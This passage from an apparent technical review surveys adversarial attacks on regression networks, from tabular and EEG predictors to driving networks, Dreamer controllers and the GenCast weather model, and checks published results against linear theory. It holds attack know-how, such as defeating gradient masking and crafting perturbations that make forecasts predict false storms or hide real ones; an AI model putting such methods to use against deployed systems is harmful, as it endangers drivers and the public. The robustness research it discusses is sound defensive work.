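Some ordinary features of regression networks can mask their gradients without making the networks more robust. A network that outputs a value between −1 and 1, such as a steering angle, may end in tanh. When the input z to tanh exceeds about 9, single-precision arithmetic rounds tanh z to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero. An attacker can avoid this by attacking z instead, because tanh z increases with z. Rounding the output, for example to whole minutes, also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can then attack the unrounded value.

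Increasing the budget is an easy way to detect such problems. The true worst-case shift can't shrink when the budget grows, because every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. If an attack shifts an estimate by nine minutes at ε = 0.2 and by six at ε = 0.4, the search has failed at 0.4. A shift that stays at zero as the budget grows also suggests a failed search. Regression has no fixed end point like the zero accuracy a classifier should eventually reach, but other examples from the data set can provide one. Suppose the budget is large enough to turn one flight's inputs into another's, and the network estimates 126 minutes for the first and 190 for the second. An attack on the first flight that finds a shift of less than 64 minutes has missed a stronger perturbation within the budget.

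Comparing results across restarts provides a different kind of evidence. If ten starts produce shifts between two and nine minutes, more starts may well find a larger one. Close agreement can be misleading, since two thirds of the starts in the flat example agree on a shift of zero.

Gradient-free attacks are the most direct check. The simplest tries random perturbations, or only the corners of an ℓ∞ budget, and records the largest shift. In the flat example, testing x = −0.3 and x = 0.3 finds the ten-minute shift in two runs. Finite differences can also work if the step is large enough to reach past the flat part. With h = 0.15, the estimated slope is 33, while h = 0.001 gives zero, as the exact gradient does. For networks with many inputs, random trials become inefficient, and perturbations computed on a second network trained for the same task may be more useful. If any of these attacks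 finds a larger shift than PGD at the same budget, the PGD result is weak evidence of the network's robustness. If none does, a larger shift could still exist, and only an upper bound on the shift can rule it out.

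## How far do predictions move in tests on tabular, brain-signal and image networks?

The two papers that extended the Jacobian attack to regression tested it in 2018 and 2021, on networks that are tiny by current standards. Their results are now of little use as a guide to deployed systems. But the linear theory predicts many of them, so a reader can check the numbers against it.

### Four tabular data sets

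Gupta and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on three public data sets and on the flight data. The public tasks are predicting a power plant's hourly electrical output from four ambient measurements, a red wine's quality score from 11 laboratory and sensory measurements, and the age of an abalone, a shellfish, from eight features. The power-plant network has 16 hidden units, and the abalone network has four layers of 256 units each.

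They compared the attack with Gaussian, uniform and binary noise, each scaled to the attacker's budget. Binary noise moves every input by the same amount in a random direction. The table gives the results for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

| Data set | Examples | Inputs | Clean mean error | Fooling error, Gaussian noise | Fooling error, attack | Mean error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | 0.0103 |
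| Red wine | 1,599 | 11 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 8 | 1.68 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 2.40 |
| Flights | about 3.7 million | 14 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 | 0.0209 |

The attack moves predicted wine quality by about an eighth of a point on a scale of 0 to 10. If the abalone network predicts age in years, its estimates move by almost nine months. The power-plant and flight errors are too small to be in megawatts or minutes, so those outputs are presumably rescaled.

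The shifts are in different units, but dividing each by the network's clean error makes them comparable. The attack moves predictions by a quarter of that error for wine scores, about 40 per cent for abalone ages, about 60 per cent for the power plant and almost 130 per cent for flights. The flight network has the largest relative shift partly because it is so accurate on clean inputs.

On the flight data, Gaussian noise raises the mean error by 0.0004 and the attack raises it by 0.0117, about 29 times as much. The symmetric percentage error is 0.45 for noise and only about twice that, 0.96, for the attack, because this measure leaves out every flight whose error shrank.

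The 0.96 is uncertain because two tables in the paper give this value for the attack on all the flight inputs, while two others give 0.91. The difference may come from separate runs or a copying error, and it is too small to affect any conclusion.

### How much stronger than noise should the attack be?

Suppose a one-output network is linear within the budget and has gradient g. The attack shifts the prediction by ε‖g‖2. Gaussian noise of length ε points in a random direction, and only its component along g has any effect. With N inputs, this component is roughly normal with standard deviation ε/√N, so its average absolute size is ε√(2/(πN)). The attack's average shift should therefore exceed the noise's by a factor of about

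√(πN/2).

The gradient cancels, so the formula holds even if some examples are far more sensitive than others.

| Data set | N | Expected ratio | Reported ratio at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Red wine | 11 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Abalone | 10 | 4.0 | 14 |
| Flights | 14 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

(Abalone has ten inputs here because the network receives the animal's sex as three separate 0-or-1 inputs.)

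The flight result is close to the prediction, and the power-plant and wine results roughly match theirs. The abalone ratio is more than three times the predicted value. A linear network would need about 130 inputs to produce a ratio that high.

A mismatch between the attack and noise budgets seems more likely than curvature to explain such a ratio. If the attack reached a steep region that random noise almost always missed, the shift would grow unevenly with the budget, but in the abalone test it doubles exactly, from 0.36 to 0.72, when the budget rises from 0.05 to 0.1. The attack's budget may have used the full covariance matrix, which permits longer perturbations along correlated inputs, while the noise followed the plain ℓ2 limit. Even this could raise the ratio only to about 12.5 with ten standardised inputs. The abalone figure therefore remains unexplained, and it is best not to cite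 it as evidence of how much attacks outperform noise.

### What the three budgets reveal about the flight network

Gupta and colleagues repeated the flight test under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets. These are the fooling errors for a budget of 0.1.

| Budget | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Binary noise | Attack | Attack divided by strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.00084 | 0.00081 | 0.00072 | 0.0095 | 11 |
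| ℓ2 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.0118 | 4.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0047 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 | 0.0220 | 2.2 |

The ℓ∞ attack causes the largest shift but has the smallest advantage over noise. Binary noise already moves every input by the full 0.1, so the attacker gains only by choosing the signs. Under ℓ1, noise puts most of the allowed perturbation on inputs that barely affect the prediction, while the attacker puts all of it on the input with the most effect.

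For a nearly linear network, these figures also measure the gradient g. The largest linear shift is ε times the gradient's dual norm, so dividing the attack column by ε = 0.1 gives an average ‖g‖∞ of 0.095, ‖g‖2 of 0.118 and ‖g‖1 of 0.22. The most influential input therefore accounts for roughly 65 per cent of the gradient's squared length, and someone who controls only that input can achieve about 80 per cent of the full ℓ2 shift. An obvious candidate is the earlier arrival estimate, which the network is meant to refine, but the input could differ between flights.

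The noise results also show how many inputs the attack changed. Binary noise moves each input by 0.1 under ℓ∞ and by 0.1/N under ℓ1, so in a linear network the two shifts in the prediction differ by a factor of N. The reported errors differ by a factor of 13.75, which fits 14 inputs, with each categorical variable coded as a single number. There would be 49 inputs if each airline, aircraft category and time slot had its own.

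The network almost certainly has one output, because its clean mean error is 0.0092 whether the output norm is ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. With several outputs, these norms would normally give different averages. The "3" beside the output in the paper's list of variables might suggest three outputs, but it may refer to input number 3, the initial arrival estimate.

The three public networks also have one output each, so none of the four tests shows how well the singular-vector attack works when several outputs share the same perturbation budget.

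### Did the attack find the worst perturbation?

Doubling the budget doubles the fooling error on the power-plant, abalone and flight networks, as expected if these networks are close to linear. On the wine network, the error rises only from 0.12 to 0.21.

A second test supports this. Gupta and colleagues attacked only some of the inputs, leaving out any categorical ones. This made almost no difference for flights or abalone. On the power plant network, leaving out one of the four inputs cut the shift from 0.0040 to 0.0034. But on the wine network, attacking eight of the 11 inputs produced a slightly larger shift than attacking all 11 (0.13 compared with 0.12, and 0.22 compared with 0.21 at twice the budget).

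The true maximum shift cannot be smaller with 11 inputs than with eight, since an attacker who controls all 11 can also use any perturbation of eight. The linear prediction is also no larger for eight inputs, because deleting entries from the gradient cannot lengthen it. Unless the two results come from differently trained networks, the full attack missed a better perturbation. Curvature is a plausible reason. The wine network has 310 hidden units and was trained on only about 1,280 wines, so it may have fitted a very uneven function. The reported wine shift probably underestimates the worst case.

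Gupta and colleagues also tried to improve the Jacobian solution with projected gradient steps, using a line search to choose the step size, but report only a marginal improvement. This is unsurprising for the nearly linear networks, where the Jacobian solution is already almost optimal. For the wine network, it is weaker evidence that the Jacobian solution is close to optimal, because a search that starts there can stop at a nearby local maximum. Random restarts would have been a better test.

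### Where repeated steps helped

Balda and colleagues found a much larger benefit from repeating the linearisation. They attacked two autoencoders, one for handwritten digits and one for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and a network that colours grey photographs. They measured output quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold. On the colouring network, repetition lowered this ratio by more than 10 decibels, so the typical pixel error at least tripled.

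Both autoencoders were more robust. The digit autoencoder removed random noise from its input but failed to remove the ∞→2 Jacobian perturbation. The photograph autoencoder resisted changes to a single pixel, but attacking 100 of the 1,024 pixels damaged its output noticeably more than randomly changing 100 pixels did. The altered grey photographs that caused errors in the colouring network looked almost the same as the originals.

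Balda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are fairly robust and that other regression networks may not be. This is plausible because the digit autoencoder compresses 784 pixels by 96 per cent, to about 31 numbers, so most directions of change in the input have no effect on the output. A colouring network has to add information that the input lacks, and small changes in the input may switch its output from one plausible colour to another. But the comparison involves three networks, different data sets and averages over 20 images each, so it is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

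The two experiments repeated different attacks, so comparing them doesn't establish that the colouring network is strongly curved and the tabular networks are not. Gupta and colleagues started from the exact solution of the linear problem. Balda and colleagues repeated the loss-gradient attack, which starts at a random point when the true output is unknown. With many outputs, its first step may not lie near the leading singular vector, and later steps bring it closer, much as power iteration does. Some of the 10 decibels may therefore come from solving the linear problem better rather than from following the network's curvature.

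The digit autoencoder supports this reading. It was small enough for the full Jacobian calculation, and a single step of the Jacobian attack was competitive with the iterative loss-gradient attacks. This result is also the best evidence in these early papers that the Jacobian attack works on a network with many outputs.

More recent work routinely uses many steps. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* compares eight attacks, giving each the same 20 inputs and 50 steps. It measures the error against a numerical solver's answer for the attacked input, which avoids assuming that the true value stays fixed when the input changes.

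One of its PGD variants uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, separately for each input. This can weaken the attack under an ℓ2 budget. In a linear network with one output, the gradient never changes, so the division leaves only its signs. The search then settles on a perturbation that changes every input by the same magnitude, which shifts the prediction by ε‖g‖1/√N instead of ε‖g‖2. With the flight network's average gradient norms, the shift after fifty steps would be about 0.006 at a budget of 0.1, half of what a single Jacobian step achieves.

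### Shifting brain-signal predictions by a fixed amount

Meng and colleagues counted how often an attack could raise a prediction by at least 0.2. They used two sets of electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The first set, from 15 people in a driving experiment, was used to predict a drowsiness index. The second, from 17 people who responded to a visual signal, was used to predict their reaction time.

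For each electrode, Meng and colleagues computed the average signal power in two frequency bands, 4 to 7 hertz and 7 to 13 hertz. They gave these features, rather than the raw recordings, to a ridge regression and to a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained some models on a random 90 per cent of one person's data and tested them on the rest. They trained the others only on data from people other than the test subject. Root mean squared errors on clean data ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, so a shift of 0.2 is about as large as the models' usual error.

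The table gives the results for the neural network. Distortion is the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation.

| Task | Training data | CW-R success | CW-R distortion | IFGSM-R success | IFGSM-R distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | same person | 99.94% | 0.59 | 99.54% | 1.73 |
| Drowsiness | other people | 100% | 0.40 | 99.97% | 1.34 |
| Reaction time | same person | 100% | 3.70 | 99.19% | 7.84 |
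| Reaction time | other people | 99.91% | 0.53 | 99.56% | 2.31 |

Success rates this close to 100 per cent hardly distinguish the two attacks. CW-R has no limit on the perturbation's size, so it should succeed whenever the model can produce a prediction 0.2 higher and the search works properly. The attacks differ more clearly in distortion, with CW-R needing between a quarter and a half as much as IFGSM-R, though it took much more computation.

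That gap comes partly from the measure, since CW-R minimises ℓ2 size while IFGSM-R limits the change in each entry. IFGSM-R also overshot, raising the neural network's average prediction by 0.22 to 0.26, while CW-R stopped almost exactly at 0.2. For a ridge regression trained on other people's reaction times, Meng and colleagues' table gives IFGSM-R a success rate of 99.94 per cent and CW-R 99.81, although they write that CW-R's rate was always slightly higher.

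Attacking the reaction-time network trained on other people's data took only a seventh of the distortion required for the network trained on the same person's data. The first network's error on clean inputs was less than twice the second's, so accuracy alone would not have shown how much more sensitive it was.

Random Gaussian noise succeeded in none of the tests, even though Meng and colleagues made it about as large as the larger of the two attacks. The number of inputs almost guarantees this result. IFGSM-R could change each input by at most 0.026, so a distortion of 7.84 requires at least 91,000 inputs. The 64 electrodes and two frequency bands give at most 128 features, so the attacks must have changed the recordings themselves. For 91,000 inputs, the formula √(πN/2) gives a ratio of about 380, so noise of the same size would typically move the prediction by less than 0.001.

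Much of the noise probably also fell at frequencies that the models ignore. The adversarial perturbations had most of their energy between 3 and 10 hertz. Noise restricted to that range would have been a harder test, though it would almost certainly have failed too.

The closed-form smallest step for ridge regression, discussed in the earlier section on classifier attacks, is exact when an attacker changes the features, because the model is linear in them. It is only approximate for these attacks, which changed the recordings, because signal power depends on the square of the recorded signal.

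Meng and colleagues plot original and altered recordings, and the curves almost coincide. They say software should also struggle to detect the difference, but they only compared average spectrograms by eye and did not train a detector. The danger that motivates their work is an attack that makes a sleepy driver look alert, but their experiments raised the drowsiness estimate. Trying to lower it only requires changing the sign of the loss, though success would also depend on how far the estimate can fall.

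### Moving the coordinates of an object in a CT scan

A network can also predict an object's position. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that assesses the quality of computed tomography (CT) images. Hospitals want to use as little radiation as possible while keeping small, faint objects visible. The network replaces human observers in tests of this trade-off. For scans of a plastic test body, it outputs a confidence score for the presence of an insert and the insert's two coordinates.

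Balli and colleagues worked with 30,000 images and trained five versions of the network on different parts of the data. A sign-gradient attack on the coordinates succeeded for about 25 per cent of images with small perturbations and 42 per cent with moderate ones. At ε = 1 it approached 100 per cent, but little of the original image remained. The confidence output was easier to attack, with a success rate of up to 75 per cent for perturbations that people could not see.

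These percentages measure how often the attack changed a score, not how far it moved the coordinates. Balli and colleagues converted the distance between the network's answer and a human's into a score of 0, 1 or 2, with wider intervals for some insert sizes than for others, and counted any change of score as a success. A tiny move across a boundary therefore counts as a success, while a long move within one interval counts as a failure. This means the 42 per cent is not comparable with the EEG results of nearly 100 per cent. An average displacement in millimetres would have shown directly how far the predictions moved.

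The sign-gradient attack used the network's own predictions as labels. With a squared loss on a continuous output, this makes the gradient zero at the clean input (see the section on classifier attacks). Rounding the confidence value to one of four levels presumably helped by making the gradient nonzero, because the rounded label usually differs a little from the exact output.

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded for 52 per cent of images on confidence and 55 per cent on coordinates. The confidence figure is suspiciously low, because the attack has no limit on the size of its perturbation and the simpler sign-gradient attack changed the result for up to 75 per cent of images. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore missed some perturbations that work, perhaps because converting the continuous output into classes gave it poor gradients. The 52 per cent reflects the limits of the search at least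 as much as the robustness of the network.

### Attacks on stated uncertainty

Some models predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. For example, a flight model might predict an arrival time of 126 minutes with a standard deviation of five minutes. An attacker can try to change the predicted uncertainty as well as the estimate.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tests both aims on Bayesian models, which average over many plausible parameter values instead of using one fitted set. To target the whole predictive distribution, the attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and one the attacker chooses. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

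In three tests with linear models, the target had twice the original mean and four times the variance. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduced the average divergence from 20.0 to 8.4 on white-wine quality and from 31.5 to 15.8 on the heating needs of buildings. On California house prices, a budget of 0.2 reduced it from 4.0 to 0.8, and increasing the budget to 0.5 did not reduce it further.

In a linear model, the predicted uncertainty is harder to attack than the predicted mean. The predicted variance is σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x, where σ² is the noise in the data and the second term is the model's uncertainty about its coefficients. The attacker can affect only the second term, by moving x away from the training examples. This term shrinks as training data is added, because Λ grows. With σ² = 1 and n examples of two independent, standardised inputs, it is roughly ‖x‖²/(n + 1). Quadrupling the variance from 1 to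 4 therefore requires ‖x‖ to be about 5.7 with ten examples and about 55 with 1,000. This explains why even a budget of 2 could not fully achieve the target in a test with ten examples. Strongly correlated inputs make the attack easier, because the training examples then vary little in some directions.

The paper also tests attacks on a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units. In the example, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The value of a bottle of quality y is exp(y²/100) minus the cost of production. With a budget of 0.5, the attack raised the expected value from 1.4 to the target of 3. In another test, with a budget of 0.7, it raised the predicted probability that a wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9.

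In the first of these results, a value of 3 corresponds to a quality of about 10.5 if production costs are negligible, but the wines in the data score between 3 and 8. An agency that rejected impossible predictions would catch the fraud without any special defence. A more cautious attacker would aim for a value just below the top of the normal range.

The figures in one of the paper's simpler examples are inconsistent. For a linear model with true coefficients −1 and 2, the paper reports that a perturbation of length 0.2 raises the predicted mean from −0.5 to 1.9. That model's gradient has length √5, so a perturbation of 0.2 can shift its prediction by only about 0.45. The reported shift of 2.4 would require a gradient about five times as long. Perhaps the plotted example used other coefficients or a different input scale.

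The paper compares its attack with FGSM at unequal perturbation sizes. Its version of FGSM changes every input by ε, while its own attack limits the perturbation's total ℓ2 length to ε. With 11 wine measurements, the FGSM perturbation is therefore 3.3 times as long. FGSM was still less reliable at reaching the winery's target, possibly because a fixed step can overshoot it.

### How much does knowing the weights matter?

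Meng and colleagues also applied perturbations computed on the neural network to the ridge regression, and vice versa. For reaction times, the transferred perturbations had less effect but still clearly raised the predictions. Both models used the same features from the same people, which probably helped the perturbations transfer. An outside attacker would first have to obtain similar recordings.

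The winery example includes results for attackers with several kinds of partial knowledge. Without an attack, the expected value is 1.6 below the target. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker who knew the training data but not the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. The table gives the remaining distance from the target for the other cases.

| What the attacker knew | Root mean squared distance from the target at ε = 0.5 |
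|---|---|
| the seven most predictive of the 11 inputs | 0.43 |
| one third of the training data | 0.73 |
| the seven least predictive inputs | 1.36 |

Hiding this network's weights would therefore have protected it very little, and hiding the data somewhat more. This result comes from one small network and four runs per case.

Attacks on uncertainty did not always transfer. In the synthetic linear example, an attacker with a separate data set and different prior assumptions failed to raise the model's uncertainty at any budget tested. This is probably because the direction that increases uncertainty depends on the model's training examples. Two models of the same task should largely agree on which inputs raise the prediction.

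## Do the attacks work on driving, control and weather models?

In tests, attacks have greatly changed the outputs of driving, control and weather networks, but it is much less clear that anyone could carry them out outside tests. These networks work on a stream of data, unlike the networks in the previous section, which each made a prediction from one complete input. An attacker may therefore need one perturbation that works for many images, and its effect can grow from one step to the next.

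### One perturbation for a whole video

An end-to-end driving network converts camera images directly into control commands. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks three such networks, which each output a steering angle and an acceleration. CILRS and CILR were trained in the Carla simulator, and MotionTransformer was trained on recordings of real drives. The attacker adds the same perturbation to every frame of a video, changing each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 2 in simulated videos and at most 5 in real ones.

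For each frame and each output, the attack minimises

(1/β) exp(−d·s/β),

where s is the shift from the clean prediction, d is 1 or −1 depending on the direction the attacker wants, and β is a constant. In the tests, the aim was to make the car steer right and accelerate. The attack adds up these losses over all frames and both outputs and takes many gradient steps.

Unlike the squared shift, this loss has a nonzero gradient at the clean input, so the attack needs no random start. Every frame's shift is zero there, so the overall gradient for each output is the average of the frames' gradients, as in the earlier attack that made every flight look late. In later steps, the frames whose predictions have moved least get the most weight. This effect may be weak in practice. With β = 2 and steering measured in radians, a frame already shifted by 29° still gets 78 per cent of the weight of an unshifted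 one.

The attack must also change both outputs within the same budget. With equal weights, it may mostly change the output that responds faster. UniAda therefore keeps adjusting the weights, giving more weight to the output whose loss has fallen less.

The table shows the average shift in the intended direction, in degrees for steering and km/h for speed. Each average covers seven videos.

| Attack | Perturbation | Steering, CILRS | Steering, CILR | Steering, MotionTransformer | Speed, CILRS | Speed, CILR | Speed, MotionTransformer |
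|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | one per video | 29.2 | 25.6 | 3.5 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| UniAda with equal weights | one per video | 22.2 | 22.6 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 17.4 | 1.1 |
| DeepManeuver | one per video | 22.6 | 17.0 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| DeepBillboard | one per video | 20.1 | 15.9 | 1.1 | – | – | – |
| Perturbation Attack | one per frame | 16.6 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| FGSM | one per frame | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 10.8 | 7.4 | −0.4 |

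CILRS has a root mean squared steering error of about 0.8° on validation data, and the attack's average shift is about 36 times as large. MotionTransformer's error is about 2.6°, and its shift is only 1.4 times as large. The effect is therefore much smaller on MotionTransformer, the only network tested with real images, even though the attacker had a larger budget there.

UniAda's evaluation borrows the error threshold from the 2020 study by Deng, Zheng and colleagues, but uses four steering thresholds, which makes the success rates more informative. On CILRS, the attack shifts steering by more than 3.5° in 96 per cent of frames and by more than 28° in 45 per cent. On MotionTransformer, the figures are 34 and 5 per cent.

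The results in the table reflect how well each method searched more than what each kind of attack can achieve. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for every frame can also reuse one for the whole video, so the best per-frame attack must do at least as well as the best per-video attack. Yet the per-frame Perturbation Attack did worse on both simulated networks than the equal-weight version of UniAda, which has the same loss. Its search must therefore have missed better perturbations. Zhang and colleagues ran the rival methods with the settings from those methods' original papers, which may not suit this task.

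The same reasoning applies to their steering-only attack on CILRS. It shifted the steering by 23.7° on average, compared with 29.2° when the attack also targeted speed. They conclude that the two aims complement each other. Targeting speed as well may help the search, but an attacker who cares only about steering could use the 29.2° perturbation too.

None of the comparisons includes random noise, but FGSM's shift of 1.0° on CILRS suggests that noise would have little effect. It also suggests that the network is strongly curved, because in a nearly linear network one full-sized FGSM step would already be the best attack on the weighted sum of the outputs. FGSM achieved almost half of UniAda's shift in speed, so acceleration may have determined most of the gradient's signs, which could also explain part of the gap between the two attacks.

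UniAda's perturbation is universal only within a single video of 15 to 66 frames, and it is tested on the same frames used to compute it. Khrulkov and Oseledets tested their universal perturbations more strictly, on thousands of photographs they had not used to compute them. An attack on a moving car would need a perturbation that works on frames the camera has not yet recorded.

The videos also don't change in response to the network's commands. In a real drive, a steering error of 29° would change what the camera records next, and the car might leave the road or recover. MotionTransformer also receives images of optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. The attack left these flow images unchanged, but a car would compute them from the altered frames.

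A change of two brightness levels is too faint to paint on a billboard. The attacker would have to alter the digital signal between the camera and the network, and someone with that access could perhaps send false steering commands instead. The attacker would also need the target network's weights, because the perturbations computed on CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR. The method is more convincing as a way for engineers to test their own network than as an attack.

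### Controllers that remember earlier frames

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) let the controlled system react as they attacked four simulated agents from the Dreamer family in 20 tasks, such as pressing a button with a robot arm or balancing a pole on a cart. Dreamer agents are world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. They compress each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that also carries information from earlier frames. An actor uses this state to output a probability distribution over continuous actions, and a critic uses it to output a value, the reward the agent can expect.

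The attacker knows all the weights and may change every pixel of the camera image by up to ε. ARB4WM compares five functions that the attacker can differentiate. The table gives the results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, on robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and on balancing and movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The score is the average task performance over a range of values of ε, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The last column counts how many of the 80 agent-task pairs were damaged most by attacking each function.

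| Target | Aim of the attack | Score, MetaWorld | Score, Control Suite | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | lower the critic's estimate | 0.497 | 0.350 | 32 |
| Policy entropy | make the actions more random | 0.468 | 0.381 | 28 |
| Policy divergence | move the action distribution away from the clean one | 0.587 | 0.351 | 12 |
| Latent state | move the state away from the clean one | 0.597 | 0.391 | 4 |
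| Dynamics | make the state inferred from the image disagree with the predicted state | 0.651 | 0.421 | 4 |
| None (random noise) | – | 0.873 | 0.819 | – |

Attacks on the value most often do the most damage, but counting how often they come first overstates their lead, because the margin can be tiny. On the Control Suite, for example, R2-Dreamer scores 0.350 under the value attack and 0.351 under the policy divergence attack. Most of the differences among the five attacks are far smaller than the difference between any of them and random noise.

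In the standard Dreamer design, the critic helps to train the actor but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so an attack on the value estimate must do its damage through the latent state, which the actor and critic share. An image that lowers the estimate probably moves this state towards one that normally accompanies failure, such as a falling pole, and the actor then responds as if the pole were falling. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a low estimate may make the agent avoid useful actions.

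The choice of starting point may also affect the ranking. In the printed algorithm, each search begins at the clean image, where policy divergence and latent drift are both zero and have zero gradient, like the squared shift in regression. The other three functions normally have a useful gradient there. The two attacks that use policy divergence and latent drift clearly do work, so something must give them a direction, perhaps the random sampling of the latent state. But they might be stronger with a random starting point.

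ARB4WM tests every attack both with one FGSM step and with ten steps of size ε/10. The paper concludes that the multi-step attacks do more damage, but its summary scores average the two versions, so they don't show how much more. Larger steps and projection could probably make the ten-step version stronger.

Because the agent has a memory, a perturbation can affect actions long after the altered frame. Write Aⱼ for the Jacobian of the latent state at time j with respect to the state before it, Bₖ for the effect of image k on the state, and H for the effect of the state on the action. In the linear approximation, a perturbation eₖ in frame k changes the action at time t by

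H Aₜ ⋯ Aₖ₊₁ Bₖ eₖ,

and the contributions of all altered frames add up. If each step preserves 80 per cent of a difference in the state, 11 per cent of it remains after ten frames. If the matrices stretch the difference instead, it grows.

Tests on four Control Suite tasks are consistent with this. For R2-Dreamer, the value attack gave a score of 0.442 when it altered every frame. Altering only the first half of the episode gave 0.678 and altering only the second half gave 0.737, so early perturbations did slightly more harm. Altering every second frame also gave 0.678, but altering every fourth frame gave 0.890, close to the 0.954 for random noise in the same frames. Three clean images in a row seem to be enough to correct most of the error in the state.

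The attack optimises each frame for its immediate effect on the chosen function. An attacker who planned ahead might accept a smaller effect now to cause a larger failure later, so the scores don't show the worst possible performance.

The attack is still hard to carry out, because the attacker has to intercept the camera images, know the agent's current latent state and finish the calculation before the next action. The tests of altered frames also allow large perturbations, up to 0.12. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, that is about 31 brightness levels out of 255, or 15 times UniAda's limit for simulated videos.

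Two ordinary image-processing steps, JPEG compression and median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood), restored part of the lost performance when the attacker did not expect them. They helped much less when the attacker included them in the gradient calculation. They recovered the least on the pole-balancing task, perhaps because they also blur the thin pole.

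Exact knowledge of the weights may matter less here than in the driving tests. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, perturbations computed on one agent, Dreamer-InfoNCE, reduced the average scores of the other three to about 0.24, while those computed on the original Dreamer reduced them only to about 0.45. The larger budgets could explain why these attacks transferred better than UniAda's.

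### Meteorologists and the worst initial error

Weather forecasters had a reason to look for the worst input perturbation long before anyone attacked a neural network. A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. This estimate always contains errors, and some errors grow much faster than others. A forecasting model advances the state in many short steps, so the Jacobian of the whole forecast is the product of the steps' Jacobians, as in the recurrent controller. Its leading singular vector is the small initial error that grows most.

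Edward Lorenz studied error growth in this way in 1965 with an atmospheric model of 28 variables. In 1992 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began to use singular vectors in its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. The calculation needs the same two products as power iteration on a neural network, Jv and Jᵀu. Meteorologists call the program that computes the first the tangent-linear model and the program that computes the second the adjoint model. Writing these programs for a physical model takes a lot of work, while neural-network software provides the products automatically.

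The initial error that grows most depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose each step multiplies an error in two variables by the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Over one step, the error that grows most is in the direction (0.38, 0.92) and becomes 2.4 times as long. Over two steps, it is in the direction (0.23, 0.97) and becomes 4.2 times as long. The perturbation that most alters Thursday's forecast can therefore differ from the one that most alters Wednesday's.

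Singular vectors rely on the linearisation, which fails for large errors or long forecasts. In 2003, Mu, Duan and Wang proposed the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, which is the initial error, within a given size limit, that most changes the full nonlinear model's forecast. Finding it is the same problem as attacking a regression network, with a physical model in place of the network.

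Forecasters, however, look for errors they may really have made. A small error that grows into a storm in an accurate model could do the same in the atmosphere, so a neural weather model should be sensitive to it too. A perturbation exposes a fault in the network only if the forecast changes much more than the real weather would. Running a good physical model from the same altered state would help to check this.

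### False storms in GenCast

GenCast, a global weather model from Google, predicts the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead from the current and previous states, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tried to make GenCast predict extreme weather at a chosen place two days ahead. They differentiate a function that returns one quantity from the forecast, such as the lowest wind speed around London, and the attack raises that quantity.

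The gradient is hard to compute because GenCast is a diffusion model. It starts each prediction from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by the two earlier states. A two-day forecast takes four predictions, or 160 denoising steps, which is too many to backpropagate through in practice. Earlier attacks on diffusion models differentiated a single denoising step at a randomly chosen noise level. That step can change the forecast much more at high noise levels than at low ones, so the gradient varies greatly from one draw to the next.

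Imgrund and colleagues instead use two denoising steps per prediction, one starting from the noisier half of the noise range and one from the less noisy half. This reduces the calculation to eight steps, and the attack differentiates through all of them together. The attack repeats this procedure 50 times with new random noise so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a single draw. They measure the result on the full model, taking the median of five forecasts.

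In tests on 100 populated places and random dates in 2022, the attack at its largest budget raised the predicted wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6°C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres. Neither of two earlier attacks, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, reached the threshold for extreme wind or rain within this budget, and only DP-Attacker reached it for temperature. Replacing the new attack's two-step approximation with a single noise level reduced its effect to 59 per cent of its original size for wind, 72 per cent for temperature and 34 per cent for rainfall.

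The attack could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from a forecast for the region the cyclone struck in 2020, and it moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. In a forecast of the 2006 European heat wave, it lowered the temperatures too far, to an implausible 5 to 10°C around the North Sea. An attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion would aim for a normal summer temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

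#### How small is the perturbation?

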